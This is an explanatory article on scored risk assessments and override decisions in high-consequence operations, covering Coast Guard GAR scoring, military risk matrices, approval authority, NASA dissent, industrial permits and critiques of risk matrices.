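# Overriding risk scores in go/no-go decisions for high-consequence operations

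## What is a scored risk assessment, and what counts as overriding it?

Organisations that run dangerous operations, such as armed forces, coast guards and air operators, often require the crew or planning staff to rate the danger of a job before it starts. They fill in a form that produces a number, a colour or a level such as "high". The form and the rules for reading it make up a scored risk assessment. Someone then makes the go/no-go decision to start, continue or call off the operation. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation attached to the score, in either a bolder or a more cautious direction. Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar choice when they test a model for dangerous abilities and then decide whether to release it.

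Many of these forms use one of two designs. An additive risk score is the sum of points for separate factors, such as weather and crew, and the user compares that total with fixed cut-offs. A risk matrix is a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. The two designs can produce different results for the same trip.

### Adding up the risk of a boat trip

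In *Operational Risk Management* (1999), the U.S. Coast Guard gave its crews a risk score called Green-Amber-Red, or GAR. A survey of officers commanding its cutters (its larger vessels) had identified six factors behind most of the risk: supervision, planning, crew selection, crew fitness, environment and the complexity of the task. The crew scores each factor from 0 (no risk) to 10 (maximum risk), then adds up the six scores.

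Suppose a crew of four is about to tow in a fishing boat with a dead engine. Nobody aboard is hurt. It is an hour before dawn, the wind is strong but should ease by mid-morning, and one of the four is new. The scores might look like this:

| Factor | Reason | First score | After a change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Experienced coxswain (the person in charge of the boat), who will also be steering | 3 | 3 |
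| Planning | Position known, route worked out in a hurry | 4 | 4 |
| Crew selection | One new member | 5 | 2 |
| Crew fitness | Short night's sleep | 4 | 4 |
| Environment | Darkness, strong wind, cold water | 8 | 4 |
| Complexity | A tow close to rocks | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 30 | 23 |

A total up to 23 is green, or low risk. Totals from 24 to 44 are amber, and totals from 45 to 60 are red. At amber, the Coast Guard asked crews to consider procedures that would reduce the risk. At red, it told them to put such measures in place before starting. Neither rating meant the trip had to be cancelled. In this example, the first total of 30 is amber. The crew then waits for daylight and lighter wind and swaps the new member for an experienced one, which lowers the total to 23, the top of the green range.

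Every entry in that sum is a judgement. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Risk Calculation Worksheet* describes each score as the user's "personal estimate of the risk".

The U.S. Coast Guard cancelled the 1999 instruction in March 2018 and replaced it with *Risk Management (RM)* (2018), which made a new version, GAR 2.0, compulsory. The U.S. Coast Guard Auxiliary, the service's volunteer branch, includes sample forms in its *PEACE Model* guide. Crews rate planning, event complexity, assets (people and equipment), communication and environment as low, medium or high. They then judge an overall level, weighing how much each element matters to the mission and how the elements might interact. Units may keep a points system for the separate elements, but they must convert the overall result to low, medium or high. The U.S. Coast Guard's announcement of the change, *Promulgation of Risk Management Commandant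 Instruction* (2018), stated that testing had shown GAR 2.0 to be more accurate, but gave no figures.

Other agencies still use the older sum, although the instruction is no longer in force. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Operational Risk Management Analysis Using the GAR Model (GREEN-AMBER-RED)* (2023) has eight factors instead of six. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)'s *Operational Risk Assessment Form* for boats has the Coast Guard's original cut-offs and a slightly different list of factors.

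### Placing one hazard in a risk matrix

A matrix deals with one hazard at a time. The standard American military version is in the Department of Defense's *Deliberate Risk Assessment Worksheet* (2020):

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
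| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

*Risk Management* (U.S. Army, 2021) explains how to choose a row for severity and a column for probability. "Catastrophic" covers death or mission failure, and "critical" covers severe injury. The Army gives rough numbers for the two most probable columns. Without precautions, a "frequent" event will happen given about 500 exposures to the hazard, and a "likely" one given about 1,000. The other three columns are described only in words. For example, "occasional" means sporadic, and "seldom" means that several things must usually go wrong at once.

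One hazard of the tow is that a crew member goes overboard as the line comes under strain. In cold water that person could die, so the severity is catastrophic. The crew judges the probability to be occasional. Together, these ratings put the initial risk in a cell marked "high".

The crew then adds safety tethers, which make a fall overboard less probable, and moves the hazard from occasional to seldom. The rating stays "high" because the catastrophic row has the same level in both columns. Dry suits, life jackets and a second boat standing by change the likely outcome from death to severe injury. The hazard moves down a row to critical and seldom, where the rating is "medium". This is the residual risk, the risk that the crew judges to remain after its precautions.

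Under U.S. Army doctrine, the commander bases the decision on the residual risk level, so it depends on a forecast of how well the precautions will work. The Army warns that this level is valid only if people carry out the precautions.

### From separate hazards to one overall level

A trip has many hazards, so the form must have a rule for combining their scores. The Coast Guard's 1999 rule was to add them, which means that low scores can offset a high one. If the crew gives the environment a 10 and every other factor a 2, the total is 20 and the trip is green. If it gives all six factors a 4, the total is 24 and the trip is amber, although no single score stands out.

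The Department of Defense's *Deliberate Risk Assessment Worksheet* (2014) instead says the overall level "is the highest residual risk level", and Morgan State University's *Risk Assessment Form*, a civilian adaptation, has the same wording. One high hazard therefore makes the whole mission high-risk, however mild the others are. The weakness of this method is that ten medium hazards count for no more than one.

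The 2020 edition changed the rule so that the overall level is now "equal to or greater than" the highest residual risk. The U.S. Army explains that several lesser hazards can combine into something worse, so a commander may rate a mission high even when its separate hazards range only from low to medium. The person setting the level may use judgement to go above the highest residual risk, but may not go below it. The Army also tells soldiers that competence, experience and lessons learned matter more than any of the codes.

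Other organisations also check individual factors, so that the total doesn't hide a bad one. In 1999 the U.S. Coast Guard told crews to make a second calculation for any factor that looked unduly high. They were to multiply severity (1 to 5) by probability (1 to 5) by exposure (1 to 4). The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service asks for specific precautions against any factor scored above 5.

Royal Canadian Marine Search and Rescue (RCMSAR), a volunteer rescue service on Canada's Pacific coast, has its crews score seven factors from 1 to 5 on its *GAR Worksheet* (2025). A total of 27 or more is red, and any single 5 also makes the whole sheet red. Six factors at 2 and one at 5 add up to 17, which would be green on the total alone, but the 5 makes the sheet red. After the briefing, each crew member holds up one to five fingers, ideally without seeing anyone else's hand. The highest number counts,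 which also makes the scoring more cautious. Because the crew has already heard the precautions, the number is an estimate of residual risk.

### What a high score obliges people to do

Most of these scores do not make the decision, and some exist mainly to start a discussion. The U.S. Coast Guard wrote in 1999 that assigning numbers or colours was not the most important part of the exercise, and that the team's discussion of the risks was critical. It kept that view in 2018, when it told units to use GAR 2.0 results in the mission briefing to promote discussion of hazards and roles.

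In other systems, the risk level determines who must approve the operation. On the military worksheet, an approval authority reads the residual risk and the plan for supervision, then marks the mission "approve" or "disapprove". The U.S. Army requires anyone who cannot bring a risk within the commander's stated tolerance to pass the decision up the chain of command. Which ranks may sign for which levels varies by service and command. In such a system, crossing a threshold changes who makes the decision. A senior officer who approves a high-risk mission is therefore following the rules, even if the approval later looks unwise.

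GAR 2.0 considers the purpose of the trip in the same step. On the U.S. Coast Guard Auxiliary's sample forms, the crew rates the gain as well as the risk. Urgent rescue is a high gain, saving property a medium one, and a public affairs demonstration a low one. A high-risk mission with a medium or high gain may go ahead only with command endorsement. The tow of the fishing boat saves property, so it would need that endorsement if the crew rated it high risk. A high-risk mission with a low gain carries the instruction "DO NOT Accept the Mission" until conditions change or new precautions justify the risk.

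Some forms are stricter. A red total on NOAA's form means "Stop", and RCMSAR does not let a red mission proceed until the crew has changed the plan and scored it again. What counts as an override therefore depends on the form. If a crew scores 46, which is red on both the Coast Guard's and NOAA's forms, then adds some precautions and sails at once, it has complied with the Coast Guard's 1999 instruction but overridden NOAA's form.

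### Five acts that are easy to confuse

People use "override" for several different acts, only some of which are within the rules. These acts also leave very different traces.

| Act | Example | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised risk acceptance | An officer with the authority to do so approves a tow that still rates high after precautions. | A signed approval, where the form has a place for one |
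| Permissive override | A coxswain with a red total sails without changing the plan or calling anyone. | At most the score sheet, with no approval on it |
| Restrictive override | A coxswain with a green total of 20 cancels because the engine sounds wrong. | Often none |
| Waiver of a requirement | An aviator whose compulsory training has lapsed gets written permission to keep flying. | A written request and a reply |
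| Adjusting the inputs | A crew cuts the environment score from 8 to 4 and complexity from 6 to 3, though neither the weather nor the plan has changed. | A form that looks normal |

Authorised risk acceptance covers only a stated level of risk. If the residual risk rises above the approved level during a mission, the Department of Defense says that operations should stop until the right authority approves continuing. A crew that continues without that approval has moved from acceptance to permissive override, even though a valid signature is on file. It is also permissive override when the person who signs lacks the authority to accept that level of risk.

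Restrictive overrides get less attention, partly because some forms allow extra caution within the rules. The military worksheet, for example, lets a commander rate a mission's overall risk higher than its worst hazard. The U.S. Army also lets commanders reserve certain missions for their own approval even when the residual risk is low. The coxswain in the table, by contrast, overrode the score by stopping a trip that it allowed.

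A waiver sets aside a requirement and may have nothing to do with the day's risk score. The U.S. Coast Guard requires its aviators to take a yearly refresher in crew resource management, which is training in teamwork and communication. Those who miss it lose their qualification but may request a waiver in writing from headquarters, which considers each request separately. A flight with an aviator who has this waiver could still score green.

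Adjusting the inputs is the hardest of the five to see. In the boat example, both crews re-scored the trip at 23, but the honest crew had waited for daylight and changed one person, while the crew in the table changed two numbers without changing anything about the boat, the people or the sea. RCMSAR requires a crew with a red sheet to re-score after a real change. Its rule that the highest individual score counts also makes quiet adjustment harder, because one person cannot lower the result alone. In GAR 2.0, the gain rating can be adjusted too. Rating a public demonstration as a medium gain changes the result from an instruction to refuse the mission to a request for endorsement.

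Services differ in how much of this they record. The U.S. Army tells units to keep the worksheet with their post-mission review records. RCMSAR tells crews to log the precaution they take against any factor that scores 4. In 1999 the U.S. Coast Guard expected no written record of quick assessments made under time pressure, and since 2018 it has left the recording of GAR 2.0 results to its manuals and commanders' standing orders. These records will therefore contain more authorised acceptances and waivers than overrides made on the dock. An investigator who counted overrides from the forms alone would record the crew with the altered numbers as having made an ordinary green trip.

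## Who may approve an operation that scores as high risk?

A high score often passes the decision to someone senior enough to accept the risk and go ahead.

Military, civil aviation and industrial rules all allow someone to approve an operation that scores as high risk. They differ on whether that person is also responsible for finishing the job on time, and on whether anyone else can stop the operation.

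### One Army helicopter flight

Suppose an Army National Guard crew wants to practise lowering a rescuer by hoist into a mountain valley at night. The Guard is a state-based reserve force that flies Army aircraft under the U.S. Army's *Flight Regulations* (2018). The National Guard Bureau's supplement, also titled *Flight Regulations* (2018), lists who in the Guard may approve what. The flight goes through three steps: initial approval, planning and briefing, and final approval.

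Initial approval is a decision to take the job on. Before anyone has worked out the risk in detail, an officer checks that the flight is a proper use of the aircraft and that the unit has the people and equipment for it.

The crew then plans the flight and fills in the risk worksheet. The U.S. Army prefers planners to split a complex mission into subtasks, so the crew assesses the flight out, the hover, the hoist and the flight home separately. The crew must write down at least what each precaution is, who will carry it out and how. The worst residual risks should go at the top of the list, where the approving officer will see them first.

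The crew rates one hazard, flying into a dark hillside, as catastrophic in severity and occasional in probability, which makes the risk high. A daylight reconnaissance of the valley and a minimum level of moonlight lower the probability to seldom, but the risk stays high, as it did for the fall overboard during the tow. If the crew moved the exercise to daytime, it could reasonably rate the probability as unlikely, and the risk would drop to medium.

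A briefing officer goes through this plan with the crew. The form then goes to a final approval authority, whose required seniority depends on the residual risk. These are the National Guard Bureau's levels for its full-time aviation facilities ("moderate" is its word for medium):

| Residual risk | Who may give final approval |
|---|---|
| Low | A designated senior instructor pilot, standardisation officer, maintenance test pilot, safety officer or training supervisor |
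| Moderate | The commander of the aviation facility |
| High | The state's senior Army aviation officer, or the commander of a training site or maintenance group, at the rank of lieutenant colonel or above |
| Extremely high | The first general officer in the chain of command |

The night flight therefore needs a lieutenant colonel's approval, while the facility commander could approve the daytime version. If the hillside was the only high hazard, writing "unlikely" instead of "seldom" on the night-time form would also let the facility commander approve the night flight.

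The Guard partly closes that route by counting any flight with a person on the hoist as at least moderate risk, even if the crew rates every hazard low. The officers in the table's first row can therefore never approve such a flight on their low-risk authority.

### What the senior officer adds

The U.S. Army passes the decision on a high-risk operation up the chain of command partly because the approver should have the resources to put precautions in place as well as the authority to decide. A more senior officer doesn't necessarily know more about mountain flying than an instructor pilot, but may be able to lend the unit a more experienced crew, find a second aircraft or move the date. The Army also wants the approver to weigh the loss against the gain, and someone higher up may have a better view of how much the training matters.

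No risk level in this system automatically rules out an operation. The Army defines an extremely high risk as one where it expects to lose the ability to accomplish the mission if exposure occurs, and even then it asks for a careful weighing of loss against gain. Under its doctrine, "Commanders need not be risk averse", and they may take on high-risk work when they judge that the benefits exceed the losses. The Army does forbid unnecessary risk, meaning risk that contributes nothing meaningful to the mission or needlessly endangers lives or resources. The commander decides whether a risk is necessary, so this rule limits the commander's reasoning more than it limits how high a score the commander can accept.

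The same commander sets the risk tolerance, the level of risk that subordinates may accept without asking. One person can therefore be responsible for the mission, the amount of risk the unit may run, and the decision to go. Armies do this so that a single officer is accountable for the result, but it means the approver usually wants the flight to happen.

The National Guard Bureau requires units to notify its national aviation staff of any flight that needs approval at the high or extremely high risk level, but it states that this notice is not an approval. Units must send the notice 24 to 48 hours ahead if possible, though for urgent flights they may send it up to 48 hours after the mission begins. The staff acknowledge each notice, but the crew does not have to wait for the acknowledgement.

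### Absence, self-approval and rescue flights

A facility commander who is actually absent may let the senior instructor pilot or the maintenance chief approve moderate-risk flights, if the stand-in has the training and is at least a major or a chief warrant officer 4. The stand-in may not approve flights that score above moderate risk.

Because "genuinely absent" could be read broadly, the Guard has its state aviation officers set criteria for it. U.S. Army Europe's *Flight Regulations* (2020) likewise requires commanders who allow stand-ins to publish a definition of the term. It also allows only the first general officer in the chain of command, or someone higher, to change the approval process, which stops a unit from easing its own rules because they have become inconvenient.

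Under the National Guard Bureau's rules, commanders who have to fly may approve their own flights if the risk is within their authority. Briefing officers may also brief themselves in some circumstances. Nobody may both brief themselves and approve their own flight for the same mission, so at least one other person always looks at the plan. That person may well be the commander's subordinate, which makes the check weaker. For other people's flights, one officer may act as both briefer and approver, although the Bureau recommends against it.

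The largest exception is for medical evacuation. Looking for a colonel to approve a flight could delay help for a badly injured person, so the Guard lets units brief and approve these missions in advance and launch as soon as the call comes. The drawback is that an officer accepts the risk before knowing where the patient is. For urgent cases, the state aviation officer or brigade commander may delegate high-risk approval to lieutenant colonels who command facilities or battalions with ambulance helicopters, and moderate-risk approval to the majors who lead the medical evacuation companies. Neither group may delegate this authority further.

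### After the signature

An approval covers the flight as planned. The U.S. Army's *Aviation Decision Making* warns briefing officers and approval authorities to be ready to adjust the briefing and the approval, because the weather, crew or fuel may change between acceptance and take-off. Once the flight is under way, the aircrew makes the decisions. *Army Aviation*, a magazine for the branch, describes the standard risk form as a contract between leaders and aircrews about how they will carry out the mission and reduce its risk, so a crew that drops an agreed condition, such as a moonlight requirement, breaks that contract.

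The National Guard Bureau requires its facilities to name each briefing officer and approver in a memorandum, along with the mission types and risk levels each may handle. Approvers may give approval by telephone or email, and someone must record any verbal approval on the mission briefing form.

It is less clear how long these records survive. Under an Army records schedule at the National Archives, units keep the briefing form, the local risk worksheets and the appointment memoranda in one file until it is 30 days old. If a unit follows this rule instead of the U.S. Army's instruction to keep worksheets with its post-mission reviews, its record of who accepted which risks can disappear within weeks. That makes those decisions hard to study afterwards, particularly the many that ended without an accident.

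An accident leaves a much fuller record, which reaches senior officers. The U.S. Army's *AR 95–1* (2006), an earlier edition of the flight regulations, required the first general officer in the chain of command to hear the investigators' findings in person after any Class A accident, the most serious category. Extremely high risks also require approval from an officer at that level.

### Accepting a risk built into the equipment

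A flight approval lasts for one mission, but a weak fuel tank in a helicopter design endangers every crew that flies the type, possibly for decades. The Department of Defense has a separate standard for such design hazards, MIL-STD-882E. Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability, much as a flight crew does, but the top risk level is called "high" and the next "serious".

Higher risks again require a more senior signer. A program manager, who runs the development or purchase of the equipment, may accept low and medium risks. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, may accept serious risks. The component acquisition executive, the service's top official for buying equipment, may accept high risks. The program office records the hazards, precautions and acceptance decisions in a tracking system. As with flights, equipment may be accepted at any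 risk rating.

A program manager answers for cost and delivery dates as well as safety, and fixing a fuel tank adds cost and delays delivery. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring a representative of the equipment's users to formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The hoist crew has less protection under the flight approval rules, which treat its agreement as given because it drew up the plan.

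### Civil flights: a score that prompts a second look

The main civilian counterpart of the Army's worksheet is the flight risk assessment tool (FRAT), a scored pre-flight form whose total places a flight in a green, yellow or red band. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, encourages pilots and companies to use one and adapt it to their own flying. It advises them to use the cut-offs to trigger extra scrutiny before the go/no-go decision, rather than to let the total decide.

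A charter company might send flights scored yellow to its chief pilot and flights scored red to its director of operations. If a crew scores a flight yellow because of a short runway, gusty wind and a first officer who is new to the aircraft, the chief pilot might replace the first officer, or ask the crew to carry enough fuel to divert to a longer runway, and then approve the flight. A private pilot flying alone has nobody to send the form to, so the person who wants to make the trip also reads the score. A yellow score can only prompt that pilot to think again or call a more experienced friend.

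The FAA has turned much of this advice into law for helicopter air ambulances. Under 14 CFR 135.617, each operator must have an FAA-approved risk analysis that covers the terrain, the landing site, fuel, weather, and human factors such as fatigue and stress. The operator must also have a way to find out whether another company has already refused the same flight. Otherwise, a hospital turned down by one pilot because of fog could keep calling other companies until one accepted.

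The pilot completes and signs the worksheet before the first leg of the trip. If the risk is above a level the operator has chosen in advance, the pilot needs approval from the operator's management, and the operator must document that approval. The operator also has to keep the worksheets for a set period.

A company that set a very high score as the threshold for approval would seldom need a manager's signature, although the FAA has some chance to object when it reviews the procedure. No score prohibits a flight, but separate weather minimums do, and no manager can waive them at the time of the flight.

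Larger air ambulance operators must also have an operations control specialist on the ground check the worksheet with the pilot and state in writing that, in their professional judgement, the flight can be conducted safely. The specialist works for the same company, so the check isn't independent, but someone who isn't in the cockpit and hasn't just been told about an injured child may feel less pressure to approve the flight. The pilot can still refuse a flight that everyone else has approved.

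### NASA: a right to disagree

NASA holds a flight readiness review before it launches a crew. Managers, engineers, safety staff and contractors examine the state of the vehicle, the unresolved problems and any requirement the mission will not meet. NASA rates individual risks for likelihood and consequence, but it does not use a total score to decide whether to launch. Instead, each open problem or unmet requirement serves as a threshold, because someone has to explain it and someone with the authority has to accept it. At the end, the responsible officials certify in writing that their part of the mission is ready.

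NASA divides authority more than the Army does. The program manager, who is responsible for the schedule and budget, formally accepts a safety risk. Engineering, safety and medical staff known as technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and they report through a line of management separate from the program. If the risk is to people's lives, those people or their representative must also consent. NASA built up this separate line of management after it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* and its crew in 2003.

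Under NASA's rules, someone who disagrees with a decision, such as an engineer who thinks a valve is unsafe, can either support it anyway or lodge a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. If they still can't settle the dispute, it can go up to the Administrator, the head of the agency.

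After a dissent, a more senior person must decide with the objection in writing, so a manager can't later claim not to have heard it. The dissent is not a veto, since the Administrator can overrule the engineers, and managers may sometimes continue work at their own risk during the dispute if they inform the next level up. This could matter far more for a launch than for a ground test that the team can repeat.

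### Industrial sites: permits and bypasses

Chemical plants, refineries and building sites control much of their dangerous work with a permit to work, a written form that allows a particular job in a particular place for a limited time. The permit lists conditions that must all be met before work may start, and it usually has no total score.

When a welder needs to repair a pipe next to a fuel tank, the welder's supervisor asks for a permit. The person in charge of that part of the plant has the pipe drained and sealed off, has someone test the air for flammable gas, writes down the precautions and signs. If the gas reading is above the limit on the permit, the welder may not start, even if someone more senior is willing to sign. When the job is over, the supervisor signs the permit back in to tell the operators they can refill the pipe.

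This arrangement separates the person who wants the work done from the person who controls the danger. The separation is incomplete because the head of the area also has production targets and may want the pipe back in service by evening. American rules for entering confined spaces, such as the inside of a tank, go further. An entry supervisor signs the permit, and an attendant stays outside to watch over the people inside. An attendant who sees a forbidden condition must order everyone out, without needing anyone's permission. Employers must also keep cancelled permits to review how well the system is working.

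Sites use a different approval to switch off a protection temporarily. Many plants have automatic safety systems in which a sensor detects danger and a controller shuts something down. For example, a sensor near the top of a tank may trigger the inlet valve to close before the tank overflows. A technician must bypass that sensor to replace it, and for an hour or two the tank can overfill.

IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, allows the plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that temporary measures reduce the risk enough. Here the measure might be an operator who watches a second gauge and can close the valve by hand. A bypass therefore resembles a waiver, but with a temporary substitute for the suspended protection. The site authorises the bypass and tracks it so that the next shift doesn't assume the sensor is working. The standard lets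 the site decide how senior the person who signs must be.

### The British legal test

Under British law, approving an operation does not discharge an employer's duty to protect people from its risks. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers speak of getting risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a miner was killed when part of an unsupported roadway collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

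A manager with a medium-rated hazard must still look for ways to reduce the risk. If a cheap guard rail would prevent most of the remaining falls, the employer has to fit it, even though the site's own matrix allows the work to continue. Additive scores and matrices show which risks to worry about, and many users take a green result as permission to stop looking for further precautions. Under the British test, no rating gives that permission, although regulators expect less effort on risks that are already very small.

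The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. This is closer to an outright ban than anything in the Army's system. Employers must keep a written risk assessment unless they have very few staff, but the law does not require a special signature when the assessed risk is high. The employer makes the judgement and, if a case comes to court, must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An HSE inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can also issue a notice that prohibits the work immediately.

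Across these systems, the person who approves a high-risk operation nearly always has a stake in it going ahead. The stronger arrangements leave that person in charge but require a second person's agreement, or give someone else the power to stop the work.

| System | Who signs when the risk is high | Does the signer also own the schedule? | Can a separate safety officer stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
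| National Guard flight | A lieutenant colonel or above; a general if extremely high | Usually | No; national staff only receive notice |
| Military equipment | The service's top acquisition official | Indirectly; the program manager, who signs for lower risks, does so directly | No, but the users' representative must concur |
| Civil flight with a FRAT | The pilot or a company manager | Yes | Only if the company gives someone that power |
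| Helicopter air ambulance | A company manager | Yes | No safety officer, but at larger operators a control specialist must agree in writing |
| NASA crewed launch | Program and mission managers | Yes | Technical authorities can withhold agreement; the Administrator can overrule them |
| Permit to work | The person in charge of the area | Often | Varies by site; in American confined spaces, the attendant must order people out |
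| Bypass of a safety system | A manager chosen by the site | Often | Varies by site |
| British ALARP duty | No special signature; the employer is responsible | Yes | Yes, a government inspector |

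## How far can the scores themselves be trusted?

In most of these systems, the rating determines who must approve a job. If the rating is wrong, a facility commander may approve a dangerous flight while a safer one waits for a general's approval. A wrong rating may also justify an override. The score may be too high when a commander goes ahead despite it, and a coxswain who cancels a trip rated green may have noticed something the form leaves out.

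Critics have found faults in the design of the forms, the estimates people enter, and how people read the results. Most of this work concerns risk matrices, and much of it comes from oil drilling, project management and public risk registers. Less of it covers the forms that flight and boat crews use.

### Small risks that outrank larger ones

The best-known critique, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), examines mathematically how well the ratings in a matrix agree with a numerical measure of risk. The usual measure is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss.

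Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Very different risks fall into the same category. In the American military matrix, for example, five of the twenty cells are rated "high", which is why the safety tethers in the towing example made a death less probable without changing the rating.

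Cox's second finding is that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. This matters more for approvals than the first, since a commander deciding on a single flight may not need to compare pairs of hazards.

Take a matrix with two rows and two columns. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. A hazard is low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. A severity of 1 means the total loss of a boat worth $100,000. Suppose also that the more damaging events happen less often, so that every hazard lies on the line where probability equals 0.75 minus severity. Here are two of them:

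| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine damage | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141, or about $14,100 | Low |
| Scraped hull | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065, or $6,500 | Medium |

The engine damage has more than twice the expected loss of the scraped hull, but it gets the lower rating. The same reversal occurs all along the line, where hazards in the low cell have expected losses between 0.125 and 0.141 and those in the medium cells never exceed 0.125. Two hazards picked at random from the line have different ratings four times in nine, and whenever the ratings differ, the larger risk has the lower one. When the ratings tie, the user has to guess. Overall, the user picks the larger risk about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

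This is what Cox meant by calling matrices "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that one tends to fall as the other rises. Many dangerous activities roughly fit this pattern. Turbulence is common and usually mild, while flying into a hillside is rare and usually fatal. An article from Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, quotes Cox's view that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive, but that negative correlation may be common in practice. Users may not notice which case they are in because, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out, categories such as "likely" and "seldom" are too coarse to detect the correlation or correct for it.

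Better colouring removes some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, explains Cox's conditions for colouring a matrix. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. A small rise in both probability and severity shouldn't take a hazard directly from green to red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends of the scale. No grid can meet that last condition for every colour, because risks of equal expected loss lie along curves and the cells have straight edges.

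Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets Cox's conditions. The cell with the highest probability and severity is red, the entire lowest-probability column and lowest-severity row are green, and the remaining three cells are yellow. Even a catastrophe in the lowest probability category must therefore be green, because that category includes probabilities down to zero.

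The military matrix breaks this rule by rating an "unlikely" catastrophe as medium, so its levels don't rank hazards by expected loss. Its designers may have had a good reason, since many people would treat a possible death as worse than its expected loss suggests. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a conference paper on industrial hazard studies, describes company matrices that rated severe but improbable events too cautiously and led to demands for safeguards that may not have been warranted. A manager who overrides one of those ratings could be correcting an error.

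### Thirty papers from the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) searched a library of petroleum engineering papers to see how engineers use risk matrices in practice. They found 527 papers that mentioned them. They kept those published in 2000 or later that both recommended a matrix as best practice and showed one, then removed repeated examples, which left 30 papers. All 30 showed matrices that violated at least one of Cox's conditions.

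They also found problems caused by how the rows and columns are numbered. Many companies score probability and consequence from 1 to 6 and multiply the two. Most count upwards, so that 6 is worst, but five of the 30 papers counted downwards, so that 1 is worst. This choice can reverse the ranking of risks. Thomas and colleagues showed this with a published example about drilling fluid leaking away in a well, where the worst possible outcome was a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas. The expected losses below are the probabilities multiplied by the mid-range costs that they used.

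| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first priority) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first priority) |

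On the more common upward scale, the blowout comes last although it has the largest expected loss.

The widths of the categories also affect how risks rank. Thomas and colleagues redrew the probability scale so that each category's upper limit was a fixed multiple of the one below. The blowout tied for first place with a multiple of 2.20 but came last with 2.25. The well was the same in both cases, and there is no engineering reason to prefer either multiple.

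Scores also compress differences between losses. In this example, the blowout costs four times as much as the loss of well control, but its consequence score is 6 rather than 5. The top category covers everything above $20 million, so a loss of about $20 million would score the same as a $50 billion one, or just below it.

The people filling in the matrix also add errors. Six of the papers gave enough data to check whether users avoid the ends of a scale. In those papers, 83% of probability scores and 52% of consequence scores were in the middle categories. These figures are weak evidence of bias, because an even spread on a five-point scale would put 60% of scores in the middle three categories, and real hazards may cluster there.

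The evidence is clearer that people interpret the wording of risk scores differently. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. Defining the terms doesn't fully solve the problem. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment that defined "very likely" as a probability above 0.9, yet participants still gave the phrase values from 0.43 to 0.99. The U.S. Army gives no number for "occasional", so two honest crews could easily disagree about what it means.

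The researchers reviewed published examples but did not check whether a bad ranking in any of them led to an accident or wasted money. They looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions and found none.

### What a total can hide

An additive score doesn't use a coloured grid, but its total can be green even when one factor is scored at 10, which is a serious fault. On the U.S. Coast Guard's 1999 sheet, a crew could score two of the six factors at 10 and still be green if the other four added up to no more than 3. NOAA's boat form labels that total "Go, Low Risk".

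Adding the factors together assumes that a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. That is sometimes true, as when an experienced crew makes a strong wind less dangerous, but a well-rested crew doesn't make a cracked hull any safer.

RCMSAR fixes this fault with a rule that any single 5 turns the sheet red. It also keeps the total, because several smaller risks can be as dangerous as one obvious hazard. The coxswain must deal with a 3 or openly accept it, and the crew must take a specific precaution against any 4 before leaving the dock. A sheet with three 4s and four 1s has a green total of 16, but the crew must still take a precaution against each 4. RCMSAR (2024) made the process compulsory for all activities on the water.

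The drawback of using the highest score is more false alarms. RCMSAR tells its crews that a 5 is appropriate whenever they are worried about a specific risk to life or limb, so one nervous volunteer can hold up a rescue while the coxswain changes the plan. That delay matters more when someone is in the water than on a training trip. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's milder rule, which calls only for precautions against a high factor, would stop fewer boats.

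### Where the weights come from

Someone also has to decide how many points each factor is worth. The U.S. Coast Guard weighted its six factors equally. It acknowledged in its 1999 instruction that Coast Guard communities might interpret green, amber and red differently for their own missions.

Flight risk assessment tools (FRATs) usually give different factors different weights. According to *Using neural networks to predict high-risk flight environments*, experts who study accident data typically assign these weights, and the form adds them up. The paper describes current tools as subjective and argues that a simple sum is a poor model of flying, where factors affect one another. On a simple FRAT, a new first officer adds the same number of points on a calm morning as on a gusty night with a short runway, though the real increase in danger is probably much larger on the gusty night.

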